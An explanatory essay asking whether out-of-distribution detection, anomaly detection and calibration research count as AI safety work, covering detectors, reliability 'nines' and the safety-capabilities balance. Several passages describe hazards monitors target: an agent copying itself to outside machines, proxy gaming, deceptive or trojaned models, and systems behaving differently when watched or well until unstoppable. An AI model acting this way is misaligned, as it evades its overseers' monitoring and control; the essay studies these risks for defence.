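# Whether out-of-distribution and anomaly detection research counts as AI safety work

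## What do these methods do, and why were they called safety research?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection techniques try to determine whether an input to a machine learning model comes from a different source than its training data. A classifier trained only on photographs of food will still label a selfie as a dish, and an OOD detector is meant to catch the selfie before that happens. Anomaly detection, a closely related method, flags unusual inputs or behaviour. Calibration research aims to make a model's stated confidence match how often the model is right.

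People disagree about whether this work belongs to AI safety. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has presented it as safety research since 2016, and later argued that it lowers the risk of catastrophe. Critics say it mainly makes AI products reliable enough to sell, which companies would pay for anyway. Some of the disagreement arises because people use one name for several different things.

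### The baseline detector

Much of the research concerns classifiers, which take an input, such as a small photograph, and pick one label from a fixed list. A classifier's training examples follow certain patterns, such as showing ten particular kinds of object at one resolution. Researchers describe the source of these examples as a probability distribution, called the training distribution. Most models are built on the assumption that later inputs will come from the same distribution, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. Nothing guarantees this once the model is in use.

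The last layer of the network produces one number per label, called a logit. A higher logit means a better match. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results are positive and add up to 1 across the known labels. There is no "none of these" label, so the probabilities for the known labels still total 100% when a picture shows something else.

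Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed about the simplest detector one could build on a classifier. It flags an input when the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, called the maximum softmax probability, falls below a threshold. The method doesn't require retraining the classifier.

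Suppose the labels are cat, dog and horse, and the threshold is 0.7. One photograph produces the logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the top probability is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94, and the photograph passes. Another produces (2, 1.5, 1). The top label is still "cat", but its probability is only 0.51, so the detector flags it. A person might then look at the picture, or the system might use a cautious default.

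A higher threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more ordinary ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

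They tried the method on images, text and speech, and on two tasks. One was to tell a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Here the AUROC was 97% for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 93% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 87% for the harder CIFAR-100. The other task was to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and there the results varied a good deal more:

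| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Average top probability on the unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SUN photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Typeface characters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Random Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

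The weblog result is not far above chance. The model in that test labelled each word with its part of speech, and blog prose is close in style to the newswire it was trained on. Hendrycks and Gimpel mark these examples as atypically close to the training data. Still, the baseline works best on the inputs that are most obviously strange, which is awkward for a warning device. Later critics of the baseline emphasized this.

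A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar images. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images would pass. With one network, the baseline then let through 34.7% of the images from an unfamiliar dataset, although its AUROC on that pair was 95.3%. Their own method, ODIN, divides the logits by a large constant and changes each image slightly to raise its top probability. The change tends to raise that probability more for familiar images, which makes the two groups easier to separate, and the share of misses fell to 4.3%. They tuned ODIN on 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset, which a deployed system would not have, though they report that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter much.

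### A bad probability can be a good ranking

In the table's noise row, the classifier gave its top label an average probability of 91%, even though static contains no digit. Reading that number as the chance of a correct answer would be badly wrong. Yet the detector reached an AUROC of 90%, which seems to contradict the classifier's high confidence on noise.

Real digits usually scored higher still. Softmax uses exponentials, so a lead of 3 between two logits becomes odds of about 20 to 1, and nearly every input gets a high top probability. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. Both numbers are wrong as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.85 would separate the right answers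 from the wrong ones perfectly.

They found a milder version of this in real language models. They gave 14 chat models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the softmax probability of the letter each model chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but the probabilities still helped to predict which answers were right. The average AUROC was 85.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, and 51.8% for Falcon 7B, the least accurate. More accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.83), while calibration error showed no clear relation to accuracy.

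The same split appears in far stronger systems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then had it try. Its confidence was a number it wrote down, not a softmax probability. On the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, the model was clearly overconfident: its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its forecasts still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough estimate because it rests on only nine successes.

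### Calibration

Calibration concerns the size of a model's confidence scores, which AUROC does not measure. A model is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, as are 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on. If 70 of 100 answers given with 90% confidence are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points.

To sum up such gaps over a whole test, researchers often use the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. In the version that *AugMix* (2019), a paper on making image classifiers more robust, sets out, one sorts the n answers by confidence and cuts them into groups B of 100. For each group one takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence and squares it. Then one averages the squares, weighting by group size, and takes the root:

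$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{n}\left(\text{accuracy}(B_i)-\text{confidence}(B_i)\right)^2}$$

With only the 100 answers above, the error is 20%. With another 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right, the error falls to √(½ × 0.2²), or about 14%. This is higher than the plain average gap of 10% because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on very hard academic questions and found RMS calibration errors between 73% and 89%. It included only questions that leading models had failed, so low accuracy was expected, but the models could have reported low confidence and mostly did not. Newer models do better on easier questions, though the improvement is uneven. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and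 was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions. The most accurate model is also not necessarily the best calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best-calibrated confidence.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model has zero calibration error if it gets every answer wrong and gives each one 0% confidence. Its confidence scores would not mislead anyone who read them.

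### Noticing the unfamiliar and coping with it

In the debate over safety, people often confuse detection with OOD robustness, which is the ability to keep performing well on unfamiliar inputs. A system can have either one without the other. For example, a self-driving car is robust if it steers correctly through its first snowstorm, and it has a working detector if it recognises the snow as unlike anything in its training and hands control to the driver.

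*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an agenda by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, sets out two aims for a model facing a new distribution. The model should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or request human input. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) later placed the first aim under robustness (withstanding hazards) and the second under monitoring (identifying hazards).

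Whether a detector should flag an input depends on how the input differs from the training data. Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, where the input belongs to none of the known classes, from covariate shift, where the class is known but its appearance has changed. Most researchers use OOD detection to look for semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which the classifier should still label as a dog. Flagging the photograph would count as a false alarm, and labelling it correctly is a matter of robustness.

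A classifier can also stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs. In one of their speech experiments, Hendrycks and Gimpel added background noise that raised the classifier's error rate only slightly, from about 29.7% to 30.4%. Because the classifier was still nearly as accurate, its softmax probabilities gave a weaker signal that the inputs had changed, with an average AUROC of 80%. They then trained an extra component to distinguish clean inputs from artificially noised ones, based partly on how well the network could reconstruct them. This raised the average AUROC to 97%.

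Anomaly detection has less clear boundaries. Yang and colleagues use the term more strictly, for methods that treat everything normal as one group and need not sort normal items into classes. In factory inspection, a typical example, the system must detect a scratched part, whatever the scratch looks like. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) instead distinguishes anomaly detection from related tasks by whether the training data may already contain some anomalies, but adds that researchers use the terms interchangeably. Hendrycks, one of the survey's authors, does so in his own work. This matters later because "anomaly" can describe an AI system's odd behaviour much more easily than "out-of-distribution image" can.

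### What "safety" meant in 2016, and what it can mean

This research was linked to safety from the start. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote in their introduction that "estimating when a model is in error is of great concern to AI Safety", citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Concrete Problems* is about preventing accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They thought accidents could be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines. Hendrycks and Gimpel's example was a medical classifier that makes confident misdiagnoses when it should pass the hard cases to a doctor.

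The same paragraph also includes a commercial motive. According to the paper, classifiers that don't indicate when they are probably mistaken may cause serious accidents or may "limit their adoption", and unflagged misdiagnoses could hold back machine learning in medicine. Critics of the case for detection as safety work later used this motive as a premise, which the paper that first made that case had mentioned in passing.

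The safety label is still used, at least at Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety. The risk index described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of AI models, including tests of overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam, deception, and help with dangerous virology.

Whether out-of-distribution (OOD) and anomaly detection research belongs under "AI safety" depends on what the term covers. In a 2020 overview of research areas, the AI researcher Andrew Critch distinguished AI safety in general from AI existential safety. He defined the first as getting AI systems to avoid risks, whether the systems are self-driving cars or superintelligences. The second means preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are morally comparable to human extinction or worse. Critch considers existential safety a special case of AI safety but objects to treating the terms as synonyms,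 partly because he thinks existential safety deserves attention without being confused with the safety of self-driving cars. In the overview, he rated OOD robustness 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety and did not rate detection separately.

There is little dispute that this research counts as AI safety in the general sense, since a detector that sends a doubtful scan to a radiologist reduces a harm from AI. To count it as safety work in the existential sense, we would need to explain how flagging an input or producing a better-calibrated confidence score makes a catastrophe less likely. We would also need some reason to think the same research does not bring the catastrophe closer by speeding up AI.

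## How could detecting anomalies prevent a catastrophe?

Hendrycks set out some of his reasons in a 2021 research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, written with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. The agenda covers robustness, monitoring, alignment (giving AI systems goals that match human values) and external safety (dealing with dangers around a system, such as a cyberattack on the computers it runs on). Monitoring includes anomaly detection and calibration.

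The agenda's model for good monitoring is the high reliability organisation, such as a nuclear power plant or an aircraft carrier. These organisations run dangerous equipment and rarely have catastrophes, partly because their staff watch for anything odd. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that organisations running powerful AI may have to work the same way, with anomaly detectors to warn the operators. The detectors would need to catch most hazards while raising few false alarms, or the operators would get used to ignoring them. That standard is demanding because if an AI system takes a million normal actions a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise 10,000 false alarms a day.

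The agenda also proposes using detectors to catch misuse. Developers can block familiar kinds of misuse fairly easily, so malicious users have a reason to try new ones. A detector that flags a new kind could trigger a fail-safe and send the case to a person. In 2021, detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise of a kind they had not seen before, so the agenda calls for better internal representations of unfamiliar inputs. It also calls for detectors that work on computer intrusions, malware and biological threats, that show where an anomaly came from, and that separate harmless anomalies from dangerous ones.

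Calibration is supposed to help people decide when to trust a model and when to override it. The paper describes calibration as harder on data unlike the training data. It also suggests teaching models to attach calibrated confidence to whole paragraphs and to give conditional forecasts, such as a 60% chance of an event if another event happens and 25% if it doesn't.

Most of this would appeal to an engineer who had never thought about human extinction, as the authors intended. In a comment for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Hendrycks explained that they avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and kept existential risks implicit so as not to alienate machine learning researchers. He wanted over a third of that field to work on safety and hoped to attract researchers with interesting problems. He would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection is "an indispensable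 tool for reducing x-risks". So he did not invent the existential argument later to justify existing work. But researchers could take up the agenda without sharing its purpose and spend years on detectors that have little to do with catastrophe.

### Reducing exposure

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, made the argument explicit, with anomaly detection as their running example. They start from an equation used in risk analysis:

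$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

The hazard is the source of danger, including how severe and common it is. Exposure is how far people or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how badly the contact harms them. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by moving away from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. The equation multiplies the factors only to show that they interact, without assigning them numbers.

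The 2021 agenda compares monitoring to a sign beside a wet floor, which reduces people's exposure to the hazard without making the floor less slippery. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's servers starts copying itself to outside machines. A detector notices the unusual traffic, and a fail-safe cuts the agent's network access. The agent still has whatever flaw made it do this, but the flaw now affects fewer people. Detection research improves only the first of three necessary steps: the detector has to notice the copying, the alarm has to reach something or someone able to act, and the response has to succeed in time.

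One objection to anomaly detection is that it protects people from a problem without preventing it. Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) list this objection in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a post in the Pragmatic AI Safety series, among criticisms they do not necessarily accept. A detector might reveal that an AI system is deceiving people, but it would not make the system inclined to be honest. The objection adds that with other dangerous technologies, protective measures are less desirable than preventive ones. Woodside and Hendrycks answer that hazards will occur anyway, so any serious attempt at safety needs a way to detect them. That seems right as long as nobody can guarantee prevention, though it makes detection a backup.

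An anomaly detector can be very useful as a backup to other safeguards. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this layering defence in depth. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous events, only 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same events. An anomaly detector therefore helps most when it misses different events from the other safeguards, and a high score on a test of the detector alone does not establish that its misses differ.

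### Counting nines

Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", following the mathematician Terence Tao. A system that succeeds with probability p has k nines of reliability:

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. A system that fails once in 100 uses has two nines. If a detector catches half of those failures and someone averts every failure it catches, the failure rate drops to 0.5% and the system has about 2.3 nines. If the detector instead catches 90% of the failures, the rate drops to 0.1% and the system has three nines. In general, averting a fraction c of failures adds −log₁₀(1 − c) nines, whatever the system's starting reliability.

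The response to an alarm matters as much as the detector. If operators act in time on only half of the alarms, a detector that catches 90% of failures prevents 45% of them and adds about 0.26 of a nine of reliability. Even a perfect detector would add only 0.3 of a nine at that response rate.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risk, unlike the risk from most products, never becomes low enough to accept, because a single failure is permanent. In a simplified model where existential catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate, each extra nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. They conclude that extra nines remain valuable, without steeply diminishing returns.

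An extra nine of reliability helps prevent a catastrophe only if the detector catches the failures that could cause one. If a system has 1,000 failures, of which 999 are harmless and one is catastrophic, a detector that catches 900 of the harmless ones adds a nine to the system's measured reliability but does nothing about the catastrophe. This could easily happen in practice, because the worst failures may look normal. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves point to Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only under monitoring, and warn that future AI agents could similarly change their behaviour when watched.

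### What a detector might reveal

Woodside and Hendrycks give the fullest list of hazards that anomaly detection could expose. It includes:

- Proxy gaming, in which an AI system scores well on a measure while defeating its purpose. In one boat-racing game, an agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and colliding with other boats.
- Deceptive systems that humans cannot easily catch, and models with trojans, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in particular secret situations.
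- Malicious users who try to turn a model to their own ends.
- Engineered pathogens, which detectors might find by scanning hospitals for images or genetic sequences unlike those of known organisms.
- AI systems that are already causing harm on a small scale, unexpected new behaviour, and early signs of other dangerous technologies.

Anomaly detection could most plausibly prevent a catastrophe by catching proxy gaming. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to AI researchers, Hendrycks described a model rewarded for its average speed, which behaves as its designers want while it is small but starts gaming the measure as it grows. He said that such gaming often comes with unusual behaviour, which a detector could flag for human review or use to trigger a conservative fallback. Deception is harder to detect this way because a deceptive system has a reason to seem ordinary. A hospital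 scanner that detects unusual pathogens might well prevent a biological existential catastrophe. But Critch's definition of AI existential safety concerns risks from AI, so it would include the scanner only if AI had helped to create the pathogen.

For several of these hazards, detection may come too late. Woodside and Hendrycks state the objection: "By the time something is going wrong, we are already dead." A detector is useless if it recognises a rogue AI system only once the system is virtually unstoppable. The same problem arises when Hendrycks and Mazeika extend their equation to divide risk by the ability to cope. If people lose control of a powerful system, that ability may be zero, which would make the risk limitless.

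Both works therefore call for detectors that give substantial lead time, and for tripwires around AI systems that nobody yet considers safe. This answers the objection if dangerous systems misbehave in small ways first. Developers who catch a model gaming its reward in testing have a chance to stop and fix it. But if a capable system behaves well until nobody can stop it, detectors may find nothing unusual before then, at least in its actions. The value of detection therefore depends partly on how catastrophes would unfold, which research on detectors does not settle.

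Techniques for catching malicious people could also help a government find dissidents. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that anomaly detectors could entrench totalitarian regimes, which by their definition would be an existential risk if a regime became permanent. They reply that the benefits outweigh this danger, but they do not estimate either. The danger surely varies with what the detector watches. A detector that looks for strange behaviour in a population is already close to a surveillance system, but one that looks for strange actions by an AI agent would be of little use to a police state.

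### Having the tools ready

Detection research could also help indirectly, by producing tools before anyone urgently needs them. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the economist Milton Friedman's view that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on the ideas lying around. If a serious AI accident made governments willing to act, anomaly detection might already be simple and reliable enough to include in regulation. The 2021 agenda says that regulators can set higher and less intrusive standards when researchers have ready-made solutions.

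Both works cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to safety are made early in a system's development. The report was about aircraft, and it is unclear how well the figure applies to AI models, which developers replace much more often. The crisis argument does not rely on this figure, but it assumes that tools developed beforehand will work on the systems involved in the crisis. A rule for AI agents would need detectors that work on agents, and research on photographs would help only to the extent that its methods also work on agents.

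Another reason to doubt the value of early work is that smarter models may find anomalies easily without it. Woodside and Hendrycks answer that even a superintelligence would probably not spot every rare disaster or new kind of attack as soon as it began. That seems plausible, but it doesn't mean today's methods would help such a system.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also rated each research problem from one to three on importance, on neglectedness (how little work others are doing), and on tractability (how much progress more effort would bring). They describe the ratings as rough. Some of them are:

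| Problem | Year | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 2021 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Anomaly detection | 2022 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty, including calibration | 2022 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In 2021, a tractability score of three meant that a large research effort would be highly fruitful, with obvious easy gains. By 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks were calling image anomaly detection one of the hardest problems in image understanding. They gave anomaly detection a two for neglectedness because many researchers already worked on it. But its most cited paper had somewhat more than 1,000 citations, compared with over 10,000 for a paper on adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to fool a model. They considered detecting anomalies in text more neglected, along with detecting anomalies that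 an adversary tries to disguise.

Nine of the twelve problems rated in 2022 received a three for importance, so anomaly detection's three does little to distinguish it. Honest AI, making models averse to power, and building moral decision-making into models all match anomaly detection on importance and tractability and score higher on neglectedness. By its advocates' own ratings, then, anomaly detection was a worthwhile part of a research portfolio but not the best problem for the next researcher to work on.

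### Dials that operators can trust

Woodside and Hendrycks make a separate argument for calibration, comparing a model's confidence scores to the dials in a chemical plant. If the dials are wrong often enough, the staff stop looking at them and miss a real warning. With calibrated scores, operators would know when to override a model, and the scores could also trigger a conservative fallback.

The comparison shows how an inaccurate number could contribute to a disaster, but the effect is indirect, because an operator has to see the number, understand it, and have the time and authority to act on it. Woodside and Hendrycks list the objection that many of calibration's effects are indirect and that people should support only work with a direct impact. They rate calibration as less important than anomaly detection, and also as less neglected, because they guess that about three times as many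 people work on calibration.

Their second, more speculative reason is that future AI systems may pursue goals that another model has learned from human values. If that model expressed suitable uncertainty about moral questions, the systems would be less likely to push the world hard towards something of doubtful worth. This kind of calibration seems difficult to check, because the usual measures compare confidence with known right answers, and moral philosophy has no agreed set of them.

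### Safety as a property of the whole system

Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is simplistic to demand that every piece of safety research reduce risk directly. Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and others, they argue that accidents in complex systems rarely have one root cause, and that safety depends on many interacting factors, including budgets, competition, regulation and staff attitudes. Anomaly detection can help with several of these. It can automate problem reports and make it cheaper to inspect systems and add safety features, and its benchmarks give researchers a concrete safety problem to work on.

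This works as a reply to the demand for a direct link, since seat belt laws and accident reporting save lives without fixing any particular car. But the same argument would justify many other kinds of work. Better software testing also makes inspection cheaper, and a more dependable factory camera could make anomaly detection more mature and less expensive. If all such contributions reduce existential risk, so does most reliability engineering, and the argument gives no reason to choose anomaly detection in particular.

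The same premise can also be used to argue for non-technical work instead. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, as a case of competition leading a company to cut corners on safety. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes the crashes to Boeing's management and governance, including financial pressure, a culture of concealment, and too much influence over its regulator. An anomaly detector does little in a company that conceals what it finds, and the summary concludes that preventing such accidents requires looking at the whole system. Hendrycks and Mazeika also quote Leveson's opinion that safety culture is the most important thing to fix.

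Adding a safeguard to a complex system does not always make it safer. *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control* (Steinhardt, 2023) observes that such systems often adapt to changes and resist them, and that small changes can have large or unexpected effects. For instance, operators who trust a detector might check less themselves or run a system they would otherwise have kept off. The AI Safety Book, a later textbook by Hendrycks, also warns that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. Claims that anomaly detection improves safety therefore need evidence even when the proposed benefit is indirect.

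In a questionnaire for researchers, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask about direct as well as indirect effects, and about a future scenario in which the work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They also ask whether the work improves safety more than general capabilities, a condition that would exclude some reliability research. They filled in the questionnaire for *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, an earlier paper of theirs with Thomas Dietterich, which showed that training a detector on varied examples of unusual data helps it recognise other kinds of unusual data. In their answers, they concede that a classifier trained on labelled examples of dangerous behaviour is sometimes more useful than an anomaly detector, but argue that nobody can collect examples of a danger no one has thought of.

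That reply applies to anomaly detection in particular, unlike the appeal to whole systems. It supports detectors for AI systems that could do great harm in ways their developers have not foreseen. It gives much less support to a detector that distinguishes photographs of cats and trucks, unless the method also works on those AI systems.

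## Does the work speed up AI, or mainly improve products?

Research that produces a detector for dangerous failures could still do more harm than good if it also brought dangerous AI closer. To guard against this, Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a project's "safety-capabilities balance", which is how much it improves safety relative to general capabilities, meaning broad abilities such as accuracy, reasoning and planning on typical tasks. They use the term "capabilities externality" for a rise in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety research.

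They don't treat capabilities as bad in themselves. A smarter model makes fewer blunders, but it can also do more harm if someone misuses it or it has harmful goals. So when a researcher raises a safety score by making the model generally smarter, the effect on overall risk is unclear. The score would probably have risen anyway, because many other people are working on smarter models.

Safety and capabilities affect each other. Pretraining a model on a large general dataset makes it more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. Some researchers consider training models on users' preferences a safety goal, but it can also raise general capabilities because users prefer smarter models.

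Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers measure a method's effect on both a safety metric, such as a detector's AUROC, and an indicator of general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They say the method should improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and that cautious researchers should aim for almost no effect on capabilities. Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can wait for other people to build them.

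Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, still applies a version of the rule. Its *AI Safety Research* page excludes research that makes AI safer by improving "a model's underlying general capabilities". The exclusion is a little narrower than the 2022 advice, since it would still allow a method that improves safety in some other way and has a small side effect on capabilities. The rule doesn't rank the topics that pass it. Hendrycks thinks anomaly detection passes easily, yet the newest paper on the page under anomaly detection is from November 2019.

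### Accuracy and anomaly detection

As evidence on anomaly detection, Hendrycks and Mazeika plot the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers against how well each one detects anomalies. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could report progress on detection just by switching to a more accurate classifier. But a method can also improve detection beyond what the classifier's accuracy would predict, and this is the kind of progress they want from safety research.

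Higher accuracy alone may not be enough for good anomaly detection. Woodside and Hendrycks extrapolate that even a perfectly accurate classifier would have an AUROC of only about 88%, which they conclude is far from solving the problem. Extending a trend that far is risky, but they also point out that some common ways of improving models make detection worse, such as mixup, which trains a model on blends of two examples.

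Most research on anomaly detection is unlikely to raise accuracy, because researchers take a finished model and look for a better way to score its inputs. For example, the earlier photograph had logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the classifier's confidence in "cat" from 94% to 74%, but "cat" is still its top answer. The top answer stays the same for every other photograph too, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't change. Other researchers retrain the model so that it represents unfamiliar inputs better. Woodside and Hendrycks judge that this does little for general capabilities, but they don't give measurements.

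Keeping the model fixed is only a convention, and researchers could abandon it. In *Safetywashing*, a term for passing off capability gains as safety progress, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warn that once a safety metric becomes popular, people will be under pressure to improve it simply by using a more capable model, if that works. They say something similar happened in research on corrupted images, where early metrics controlled for capabilities but later work moved away from them.

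The ImageNet plot is from 2022 and covers only image classifiers. Ren and colleagues measured how closely many safety benchmarks track capabilities, but they left out anomaly detection because it had no well-established benchmarks. The nearest evidence for language models is Plaut and colleagues' finding that more accurate chat models tended to have higher AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones. That task differs from spotting unfamiliar inputs, but the pattern resembles the one in the plot.

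If detection improves as models improve, safety benefits, but there is less reason to work on detection. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to favour problems that will persist as models grow. Based on the 88% figure, anomaly detection in images seems to be one of these problems, though a similar extrapolation for today's AI agents would be more useful.

### Why the measure of calibration matters

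Better measurements exist for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Ren and colleagues ranked 26 chat models and 44 standard image classifiers by accuracy and by calibration, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and they considered anything below 40% low. Ordinary capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

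The result depended almost entirely on the calibration measure. The correlation with accuracy was 20.1% for language models and 15.2% for image classifiers using the RMS calibration error, but 95.5% and 98.5% using the Brier score, another common measure.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Let c be a level of confidence and a the share of answers at that level that are right. The score then splits into two parts, each averaged over all the answers:

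$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\text{average of }(a-c)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\text{average of }a(1-a)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The first part is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second would be the same whatever confidence the model had stated for each group of answers, and it shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Three imaginary forecasters show how much this matters:

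| Forecaster | Confidence | Share right | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts fair coin flips | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Answers easier questions, well calibrated | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0.09 |
| Answers easier questions, overconfident | 100% | 90% | 10% | 0.10 |

The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but the coin forecaster's Brier score is much worse because nobody can predict a fair coin. Even the overconfident forecaster easily gets a better score than the coin forecaster. A company that reported only Brier scores could therefore present a more accurate model as a better calibrated one. Woodside and Hendrycks warned safety researchers in 2022 not to use the Brier score as their main summary of calibration. The score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model whose accuracy doesn't change.

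So calibration passes Hendrycks's test when measured by RMS error. Many calibration methods also adjust a finished model without changing its accuracy, as in the example with the logits. But a low correlation with accuracy means only that more accurate models had not been reliably better calibrated. It doesn't show that calibration is worth working on.

These results come from models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now far behind the best. Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. In the 2026 *ConfidenceBench* test, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. On MASK, a March 2025 honesty benchmark listed by the Center for AI Safety, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. MASK tests whether a model states what it believes, which is different from calibration, but honesty is another safety property that did not improve with model size.

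### Would companies do it anyway?

Hendrycks's test does not count commercial value. Suppose a classifier reads 100 medical scans and gets 90 right. A detector sends the 20 most doubtful scans to a doctor, including eight of the ten the classifier got wrong. Of the 80 scans left, the classifier gets 78 right, or 97.5%. The classifier is no more capable than before, but a hospital might now be willing to buy it.

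In 2020, Critch rated OOD robustness (not detection) 1 out of 10, which tied for the lowest score among ten areas, while interpretability got 8. His main reason was that companies would mostly use progress on robustness to deploy more AI more quickly. He also thought that researchers in the area seldom reflect on society and human values, which leaves them somewhat unaware of the consequences of the technology they help build.

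Critch did not think the area needed much more help, either. He scored its neglect, meaning how far technical progress falls short of what is needed, at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and predicted 1 for 2030. Companies can't sell unreliable AI products, so they already have strong reasons to pay for robustness.

The worry about faster deployment also applies to detection, as the hospital example shows, but the point about incentives applies less well. A company wants to catch failures that would lose it customers, but it has much less reason to pay for a detector of rare disasters that would mostly harm other people. Hendrycks and Mazeika list rare, highly consequential events and widely spread harms among the signs that a problem is likely to be neglected.

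Critch's two complaints also weaken each other. If companies would soon do the same research anyway, an extra researcher adds little safety but also does little to speed up deployment, so a researcher can speed up deployment a lot only by doing work that companies were not about to do. The objection is strongest when the research is slightly useful to companies and even less useful against catastrophes, which could well describe some work on image detectors.

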